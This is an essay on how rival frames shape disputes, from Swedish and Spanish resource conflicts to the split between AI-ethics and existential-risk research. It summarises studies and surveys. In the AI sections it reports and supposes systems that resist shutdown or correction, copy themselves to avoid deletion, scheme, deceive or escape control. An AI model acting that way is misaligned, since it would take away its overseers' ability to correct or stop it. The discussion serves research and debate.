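Craps and Brugnach accept that producing knowledge jointly is futile unless the people who should be included have the rights and means to take part fully. The mine's opponents wanted the law to require Sami consent for intrusions on their traditional land. Such a law would give a mining company a strong reason to negotiate, but it would also let the Sami stop a mine that many of their neighbours want. Deciding whose consent is required is therefore a large part of deciding about the mine.

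### Delay and false balance

Working together takes time. Enviweb reports that after a decade, a shared vision was only beginning to emerge in the Guadiana. Even this modest success is uncertain, because the five strategies and the participatory exercises both came from one research project, NeWater.

Delay also favours whoever benefits from the existing situation. In the Guadiana, the wells keep pumping while people talk. At Kallak, every year without a permit benefited the mine's opponents, and its supporters complained bitterly about how long the authorities were taking. A deadline can help, provided the authorities announce what they will do if nobody agrees by then. But if one side likes the announced outcome, it has little reason to compromise and may wait.

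A more serious danger is false balance, in which people treat a false factual claim as one more perspective. Craps and Brugnach's view of truth makes this more likely. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, they write that people should provisionally accept a finding as true because it came from a procedure whose rules the participants agreed on, not because it corresponds to an objective world. They add that nobody can impose truth on groups who were not consulted or did not consent to the procedure. They also hold that scientific knowledge must pass review by all the well-informed people involved, as well as by other scientists.

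This would give a polluter something close to a veto over evidence of pollution. *Whose waters, whose nutrients?*, a study of a Spanish lagoon, describes how people in many places used to see phosphorus from towns as the main cause of eutrophication, in which excess nutrients feed blooms of algae. They recognised the important role of nitrogen from farms only after long battles and a great deal of evidence. That might have taken even longer if every farmers' organisation had needed to consent to the finding. The early focus on phosphorus also shows that people outside the prevailing view need a way to challenge it, but they can do that by producing evidence, without a right to approve the result.

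Producing knowledge jointly is easier to defend if the participants choose the questions together and use evidence to answer them. For example, farmers should have a say in whether a study of the lagoon also considers their incomes. They should also be able to inspect the methods and ask for another laboratory to repeat the measurements.

### Evidence that talking helps

Nobody appears to have tested all five strategies against one another in similar disputes. Dewulf and Biesbroek presented their strategies in 2018 as a repertoire, without ranking them, and called for research into how well they work. Raadgever and colleagues found that Dutch water boards use many of the strategies for managing uncertainty that researchers have described. This shows that the strategies can be used in practice, but not which ones work best.

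*Deliberative Teaching as an Emergent Field*, a review, describes the most direct comparison of dialogical learning and persuasion. In this experiment, Spanish seventh-graders discussed energy sources and climate change with classmates who disagreed with them. The researchers told some pupils to convince the others and some to reach a consensus, while a control group worked alone. The pupils who sought consensus did best, and they developed and combined their ideas more. Those who tried to persuade one another had shorter, more closed discussions. This supports dialogical learning over persuasion, but the pupils' livelihoods were not at stake.

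In *Relational quality and uncertainty in common pool water management*, Brugnach, de Waard and colleagues (2021) had groups of five strangers play an irrigation game for money. The players had plots along an imaginary canal. In every round, they decided how much water to take and how much to contribute to the canal's upkeep. If they contributed too little, up to half the water leaked away. Some groups could not communicate at first, some could chat privately with anyone in the group, and some could chat only with assigned partners. The groups that could choose their chat partners contributed significantly more than either of the others.

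The researchers later let the silent groups hold a discussion and then chat freely. The average contribution of the player at the far end of the canal, who got only what the others had left, rose from 0.97 to 3.07 units of the game's currency. The researchers call the experiment exploratory and say that it needs more observations. It is also better evidence about cooperation than about ambiguity, because the players already agreed on the problem that talking helped them with. They all had the same description of the canal and could earn money in the same way.

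Studies of real disputes are more relevant but harder to interpret. Jens Newig and colleagues compared three cases of public participation in water management. According to a summary of their report by FDSD, an organisation concerned with democracy and sustainable development, the most effective plans came from a well-facilitated process in which the organisers and stakeholders really talked to each other. With only three cases, it is hard to rule out that the dispute in that case was the easiest.

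Buchecker and colleagues used questionnaires to measure people's views before and after a planning process in the Hasli valley in the Swiss Alps, where 62 people took part in ten workshops between 2015 and 2017. They grouped participants and other members of their organisations by whether their main concern was nature protection, farming or hydropower. The three groups moved closer together on most questions, but conservationists and farmers moved further apart on some. The number of beliefs on which the groups differed significantly fell only from 11 to 9. When the researchers asked people directly whether they had changed their attitudes, all three groups tended to say they had not.

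Yet the participants agreed on several projects that combined flood protection with river restoration, although many had been sceptical about restoration at the start. All three groups had wanted flood protection from the beginning. This looks more like an agreement that people accepted for different reasons than a new shared frame, though Buchecker and colleagues emphasise how far views converged. Their study had no control group, and they thought outside influences unlikely because the issue was mainly local. But one of the beliefs that changed was that "we should do more for climate protection", and people in the valley must have heard about climate protection outside the workshops.

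At Kallak, researchers and the municipality held meetings separate from the company's consultations. People on both sides said the meetings were fair and that they came to understand and respect one another more. Johansson calls this *meta-consensus*, meaning that people accept each other's frames as legitimate while still disagreeing about what to do. Over the five years, however, the two camps moved further apart on the mine itself, and groups that had been undecided took sides. The meetings also had no formal connection to the permit decision, which may have made it easier to be respectful because nobody risked losing the mine or the land by listening.

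## How do researchers on present harms and on existential risk frame AI?

The supporters and opponents of the mine at Kallak were arguing about one permit and could meet to discuss it. Researchers who study AI risks are not debating a single decision, and many write for different readers. Observers usually divide them into two communities. Researchers in *AI ethics* mostly study present harms, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Many people associate *AI safety* with existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defines existential risk as the potential for outcomes that would wipe out humanity or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive.

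### Two descriptions of the problem

A typical case for AI ethics is a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. The problem is that a system treats some people worse than others, and the harm has already happened to particular patients. Researchers can look for evidence in what the system did, for instance by auditing its decisions, or ask the people affected.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports that AI ethics researchers trace such failures to social and technical systems that carry old inequalities into new decisions. Fixing the software may therefore not be enough, because someone must also ask whose interests it serves. The remedies the paper lists include involving the people affected in a system's design and giving regulators more oversight. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller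 and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, emphasizes that someone should have to answer for what an AI system does.

The best-known illustration of existential risk is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a machine far more intelligent than people whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or to turn their bodies into paperclips. Kasirzadeh explains that the argument has two premises. The first is that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily have better goals. The second is that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

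Researchers on existential risk worry that people may lose control of a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal. This would harm everyone, including people who would otherwise have lived later. Because the harm lies in the future and could happen only once, researchers can't wait to learn from a first case and have to rely on arguments, scenarios and tests of today's models. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) report in *The Stories We Govern By* that people who warn of existential risk want technical research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and strategies for containing the technology worldwide. Much of the work therefore falls to AI developers and to governments acting together.

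We can see the difference in evidence from a count by Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics. Many papers used more than one of these methods or kinds of evidence:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
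|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Automated metrics are the most common evidence in both fields, so the fields differ less than the health-care case and the paperclip machine suggest. But ethics researchers draw evidence from people and institutions much more often. Silva and Oduro also found that safety abstracts tend to describe what a model does, using words such as "attacks" and "outputs", while ethics abstracts name groups and the unfairness they suffer. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11 per cent of the safety abstracts and 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts. An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm, which lowers the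 safety figure.

The two frames also differ in what Dewulf calls embedding, the choice of which element to treat as the larger whole. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Silva and Oduro quote, said in a 2023 interview that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". He treats every other problem as part of the question of survival. Silva and Oduro reverse this by putting the question of who counts as human before the question of how humanity might survive. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they argue that Western thought has long taken one kind of person to stand for all of humanity, and that this determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias.

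Johnson's thesis *Measuring the Machine* (2026) traces the split to different ideas about knowledge. Functionalists define a capability by what a system does, so they can give a model a task and score the result. Constructivists think that knowledge and meaning depend on social context, so they study a system together with the people who build and use it. Johnson offers this as one way of looking at the dispute. It fits some of the work better than the rest, since an ethics researcher who measures a face-recognition system's error rates is also scoring results.

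### Labels that do not match the risks

Johnson also warns that researchers contest the communities' names and that the borders between the communities are fluid. The name "AI safety" is the most problematic. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines the field as covering everything from immediate failures to existential dangers. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that peer-reviewed safety research addresses a wide range of risks, and it objects to treating the field as mainly a response to existential risk. In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* noted that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length.

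Silva and Oduro's count supports the same conclusion. They used a narrow definition of AI safety that focuses on highly capable systems and includes loss of control and catastrophic risk. Yet only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, had one of the four most obviously catastrophic topics as their main subject. Of these, 14 were about scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 about controlling systems that might resist and 1 about biological risk. Almost three quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training.

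The 28 papers were classified by topic, regardless of why people did the research. Someone might study a model's internal workings because they fear that a future system will deceive its makers, but their paper would count under interpretability. Silva and Oduro also put 113 papers on supervising systems that are hard for people to check, and 37 on the theory of how agents reason, into other categories. Including these would bring the total to 178, about 8 per cent. Their sample of conference papers also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much safety research appears. The count does show that few safety papers at these conferences have a catastrophe as their main topic.

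The label "AI ethics" is also imprecise. In Silva and Oduro's collection, almost half of the ethics papers from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, concern privacy, whereas the subjects at specialist ethics conferences include governance and public participation. People who emphasise present harms can also take long-term risks seriously. Loi and colleagues say that AlgorithmWatch does, but they think that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken efforts to govern AI. A person's field is therefore only a rough guide to how that person frames AI.

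### How often each field addresses the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers to find out how researchers in AI ethics and AI safety deal with each other's field. They took all 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, since these began in 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they extended an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, which gave them 1,780 papers. Many of the safety papers were therefore included because of who wrote them rather than where they were published.

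They then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The score for *engagement* measures how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, or with the tensions between the fields. The score for *integration* measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high. The two scores together yield four modes, and 3,536 papers had a full text to classify:

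| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other side. In compartmentalised coexistence, they present both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where those concerns conflict. In critical bridging, they look for common ground and say openly where they still disagree. The other 95.4 per cent of papers count as disengaged.

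Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage" with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring gives the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field, whatever the reason. The safety collection includes, for example, a paper on how to define continual reinforcement learning, in which a system never stops learning. If that paper doesn't discuss racial discrimination, it is probably because its subject is something else. About 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and we cannot tell from this which of their authors had considered the other field and set it aside.

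The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including 100 from the disengaged group. Their agreement with the language model was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures do not come from independent judgements.

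Even when the two fields study the same subject, they frame it differently. Developers sometimes publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it. Safety researchers mainly ask who might misuse such a model. Ethics researchers are more likely to ask who is accountable for it, or who controls AI and can afford to use it. Safety researchers also want explanations of how a model works so that they can monitor and control it, while ethics researchers want explanations that help people who are subject to its decisions. The two fields differ here much as the power plant and the sand miners did over the sediment in the Tabacay. A model with published weights could be easy to misuse and also help prevent a few companies from controlling AI.

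Few papers reject the other field's approach outright. Ethics researchers do so in 1.5 per cent of their papers, and safety researchers in 0.3 per cent. Some of the ethics researchers argue that attention to future catastrophes hides harm that is happening now. Others say that fears of losing control assume AI systems work much better than many do. This second objection is about facts, so even the openly hostile papers disagree about more than framing.

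### Who works with whom

To study collaboration among safety and ethics researchers, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers'.

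The overall figure is correct if every author belongs to one of two groups, even though it exceeds both of the others. For every 100 ties between the fields, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1 per cent, would be within a field. But 51 per cent of these authors were "mixed", meaning that their papers contained keywords from both fields. The calculation must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one side, so the figure does not show them as a separate group.

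Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that communication between the fields depends on a few people. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of these chains. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of this dependence arises because some people have many more co-authors than others. Their evidence on the distance between the fields is stronger. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs from different fields could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. The two fields are separate, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

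It is also unclear how much this separation has to do with existential risk. Silva and Oduro's own collection included 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety research, but only 27 per cent of these met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition of safety. Most of the rest were about the reliability of ordinary models or about general machine learning. Much of the separation may therefore be between engineers who make software more robust and researchers who study its social effects. People also tend to write with colleagues from their own department, so two researchers may frame AI in the same way without having met, and co-authors may care about their joint paper for different reasons.

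### Can strangers have rival frames?

On the interactional view, different frames cause difficulty only when the people who hold them have to deal with one another. If researchers in the two fields rarely work together or discuss each other's positions, there may be no ambiguity between them yet.

An official who has to use both literatures could be in the merchant's position. Suppose a government can pay for one team to test AI systems before public agencies buy them. After reading the ethics papers, the official plans to check whether the systems make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. After reading the safety papers, the official plans to check whether they disobey instructions or hide what they are doing. Both plans are sensible, but there is money for only one. The official therefore faces ambiguity, even if none of the researchers ever has.

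Companies already choose between these framings. Silva and Oduro describe the frameworks in which leading AI developers say what will make them add safeguards or stop work on a model. Most list dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as reasons to act. Few list discrimination, although those of the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere do. An employee who has to apply such a framework works within a frame that someone else chose.

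Researchers in the two groups do interact, however. Johnson describes heated arguments on social media and at conferences, and public wagers between opponents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss such exchanges. They also describe the two fields as competing for attention and funding, so one group's success can affect the other even if they never speak. Journalists also bring the groups together. In a 2023 interview with CNN, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of present harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Hinton was defining his concern by contrast with Gebru's, which is framing in the interactional sense.

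An official who follows the news may therefore conclude that the two groups contradict each other, while one who reads only the conference papers may hardly notice that they are connected. The studies by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, Roytburg and Miller, and Silva and Oduro all used published papers, so they don't show how the frames change when researchers from the two groups meet. To study that, somebody would have to record and analyse their conversations, as Dewulf did with development projects in Ecuador.

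### Existential risk from smaller harms

Kasirzadeh tries to connect the two concerns with a different account of how an existential catastrophe might happen. She calls the usual account *decisive*, because it involves a sudden, large event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In her *accumulative* account, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

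She lists harms that could build up in this way, including manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and job losses. For example, fabricated news might make people distrust elections, automated attacks might repeatedly close banks, and millions of people might lose their work to machines. A country might survive any one of these alone. But people who distrust their government may ignore its instructions during a bank failure, and a government with less tax revenue has less money for repairs. A drought or a small war that the country could once have coped with might then bring it down.

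The two accounts differ partly in how they define a catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, as Kasirzadeh quotes him, uses the word for "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad in total. Under that definition, a slow accumulation of events cannot be an existential catastrophe, however it ends. If we ask instead how AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, a single event and a slow accumulation are both possible answers, and people can prepare for both.

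Whether harms accumulate like this is an empirical question. Societies also repair damage between shocks, and a scandal over one harmful system may lead to laws that prevent others. The accumulative account holds only if damage outpaces repair and eventually passes a point of no return. Kasirzadeh discusses how people might look for such thresholds but leaves estimating them to other research. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that debates about AI safety have considered too narrow a range of causes. Including the gradual route widens that range but does not establish how likely the route is.

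Kasirzadeh's account gives researchers on existential risk a reason to study discrimination and false information, but it offers less to researchers who already study them. If a hospital's software overlooks a sick patient because she is Black, she is wronged whether or not the error contributes to the fall of civilisation. A researcher who used only this account would have to rank such cases by how much they weaken society, and might put harm to a small, powerless group near the bottom. To keep both frames, people would have to count the injury to the patient separately from the danger to society.

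Some problems connect the two fields directly. Developers train language models to avoid toxic text, and many of them regard this as safety work. Silva and Oduro point to several papers which found that methods for detecting or removing such text harm speakers of African American English. The papers presented these results as ethics research. But an engineer who wants a safer model and a researcher who wants to protect those speakers would need the same test, because both have to know what the filter removes.

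## Would better evidence end the dispute between present harms and existential risk?

The dispute over which risk deserves attention first looks at least partly factual. People disagree about how capable AI will become, how soon, and whether people can keep control of it, and time will answer much of this. If a system escaped from its developers and defeated every attempt to shut it down, few people would still call the danger speculative. If developers instead found a reliable way to control very capable systems, people would have much less reason to fear extinction, and researchers who now work on that risk could turn to other problems.

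The usual argument for existential risk consists largely of such claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) adds two premises to those behind Bostrom's paperclip machine: that developers cannot specify exactly what they want, and that a system could become far more intelligent than people by improving itself. Such a system might then resist the developers' attempts to correct it. Someone who doubts any of these claims may put present harms first without caring less about humanity's survival.

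### Why people disagree about extinction

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to find out why. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents work together on the question that divides them. Eleven of the participants were sceptics, and nine of these were "superforecasters". Most superforecasters finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The other eleven participants were experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had recommended them.

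At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap. Participants also had time to think, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

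The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close about 5 per cent of the gap between opponents, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair.

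That leaves about 95 per cent of the gap, but much of the rest may still be factual. As the institute points out, no single question is likely to promise much convergence between people who disagree a lot, since otherwise they would already disagree less. Arithmetic also works against quick agreement. Suppose both groups accept a finding about AI that, like the survey of the water table, multiplies everyone's odds by ten:

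- The worried group goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 10 to 4, or from 20 to about 71 per cent.
- The sceptics go from odds of 1 to 832 to odds of 10 to 832, or from 0.12 to about 1.2 per cent.

The gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. After two more findings of the same strength, the worried group would be almost certain and the sceptics would be at about 55 per cent. If the first finding had been equally strong but reassuring, the worried group would have fallen to about 2.4 per cent. Shared evidence could eventually bring the groups together, but bad news would first drive them apart. They would also have to agree on what counts as evidence, and few of the questions that mattered most to one group mattered as much to the other.

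The worried participants and the sceptics both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about how often AI systems would then develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

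Some of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. Both groups were estimating the probability of the same event, which will either have happened by 2100 or not, so these starting points aren't rival frames. The groups' failure to converge also doesn't show that the dispute is about something other than facts. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, only about 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

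In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in existing interviews. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, and had language models break each guest's arguments about AI into premises and supply unstated ones. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and judged the conclusions contradictory in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. Within these pairs, they looked for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

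| What the speakers disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| What words mean | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Forecasts make up a quarter of the roots, and forecasts and causal claims together make up two thirds. Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects very capable AI to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves, and thinks people will get no second chance after a failure.

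This method can hardly detect differences in framing. Koçak and colleagues count a disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same proposition, but people with different frames may be answering different questions. A guest who ignored extinction because she wanted to talk about discrimination would not appear in the comparison. The institute's study has a similar limit, because its sceptics had agreed to spend eight weeks on extinction. Both studies help explain why people disagree about the size of the risk, but not why some researchers would rather work on something else.

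Arguments about harms closer to the present vary in kind. When podcast guests disagreed about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. When they discussed AI and human relationships, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs were contradictions, and a third of the disagreements concerned values. For example, one guest said that AI companions reduce loneliness. Another did not dispute the measurements but doubted that comfort from a machine was the right thing to measure.

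Surveys can reach people who would never join a debate about extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports how far 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and think catastrophic risks are overstated. Those in the other think AI may become an agent that tries to preserve itself and escapes control. Most of the beliefs that separate the clusters are predictions about machines, though Field did not calculate what share of the disagreement they explain. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI was 1.3, compared with 2.9 for other academics. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

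Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research. Of all the respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the idea. When Field had the experts read a short passage, such as an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI alignment, their views hardly changed.

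Some of the survey answers have little to do with predictions. Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk today was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a view a person can hold whatever they expect from future machines.

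### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people who emphasise present harms say that attention to extinction takes money, talent and political interest away from the damage AI is already doing. Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that some of the effort goes into safeguards that nobody can design before the dangerous system exists. Whether this diversion happens is a factual question, whatever one thinks of extinction.

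In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause in the first experiment, the likelihood and severity of various outcomes in the second, and all three in the third.

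The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

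These experiments cast doubt on the idea that worrying about one risk makes people forget another, but they provide much less evidence about funding. A participant can rate two risks nine points each, but a foundation cannot give the same ten million dollars to both. A few officials and donors decide how to divide most of the funds, and they have heard the arguments for years, whereas participants read five headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the results weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

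Evidence about institutions is mixed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on existential risk, received more than $600 million for such work in 2024. Silva and Oduro found that safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of the conference papers they studied in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics research. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), ethics researchers also complain that the other side has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential positions, though some on that side deny there is any imbalance.

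Swoboda and colleagues, however, point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations. One member of the group works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group has a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check these examples. The distraction argument may hardly apply outside the richest countries. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that African governments' AI strategies, where they deal with safety, focus overwhelmingly on near-term concerns.

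None of this shows what would have happened otherwise. The donor behind the $600 million might have given it to cancer research instead, and few of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted are mainly about catastrophe. A proper test would follow the same funders and legislatures over several years to see whether the share for present harms fell when existential risk became prominent, and whether it fell further than in similar bodies that ignored the subject. Researchers would also have to do more than count mentions. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) covers 684 federal documents, and most of those that mention a particular risk give it no more than a few sentences.

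Even a perfect study of budgets would settle only part of the dispute, because calling a transfer of money to work on existential risk a "distraction" implies that the money should have stayed where it was. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent would call the same transfer a sensible response.

### Four parts of the dispute

By the four-question test, this dispute involves facts, words, values and framing. The factual part is the easiest to find. In Field's survey, 35 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People could agree in advance on a test of this claim, such as whether a model with access to other computers copies itself to avoid deletion. If the model copied itself, that would refute the word "always", but if it didn't, we still wouldn't know what more capable models will do.

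Silva and Oduro's claim that "anti-Blackness is, indeed, catastrophic" illustrates a conceptual dispute. Many researchers on existential risk would disagree, because they reserve the strongest words for events that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Silva and Oduro mean that racism has reorganised human life, labour and land around the world to serve a small elite. If both sides gave up the word "catastrophic", they could each accept much of what the other says about the world. The word choice still matters, because AI companies' safety frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks and leave out discrimination.

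Existential-risk researchers use words inconsistently too. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" without distinguishing them. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts who state a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, another existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of power, and many give no date. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Because the question covered a longer period as well as more outcomes, we can't say how much each change contributed to the agreement.

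The clearest value dispute is over people who do not exist yet. Effective altruists, as Roytburg and Miller describe them, treat the reduction of existential risk as a long-term moral priority. How strong that priority is depends partly on how much future people count. Suppose a programme would lower the probability of extinction by *p*. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *F* the number who would otherwise live later, and *w* the weight of one future person compared with one living now. The expected benefit, in present lives, is

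*p* × (*N* + *wF*).

Suppose 8 billion people are alive now, 800 billion more would live later, and a programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand. If future people count for nothing, the programme is worth 800,000 lives. If they count as much as present people, it is worth about 81 million. A rival programme that was certain to save two million people today would be better on the first view and far worse on the second. The two programmes are equally good if a future person counts for 1.5 per cent as much as a present one.

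This result also depends on the facts. If the programme lowered the risk by one in a thousand, it would be worth eight million present lives and would be the better choice even if future people counted for nothing. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. But no choice of *w* can represent the belief that unfair treatment wrongs a patient regardless of the effect on humanity's prospects.

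Differences of framing remain even when people agree on all of this. Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers see alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers see it as a problem of justice. Both could be right. If a system did exactly what its owner wanted and never resisted correction, the problem of control would be solved, but people could still ask whose interests the owner serves. A company could also choose a system's goals fairly and then lose control of it. The two questions compete when a legislature has to decide what a company must prove before it releases a model.

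Present harms and existential risk may not be the only two frames. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the usual stories of utopia and catastrophe nor the focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to the global South. Someone who sees AI mainly as a continuation of colonial injustice may think that neither camp addresses the problem.

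### What rapid progress changed in 2026

If the dispute were entirely about what AI will be able to do, the fast progress of 2026 should have narrowed it considerably. Opinions on timing have moved closer together. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares predictions of how much AI will affect society by 2040, made in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them.

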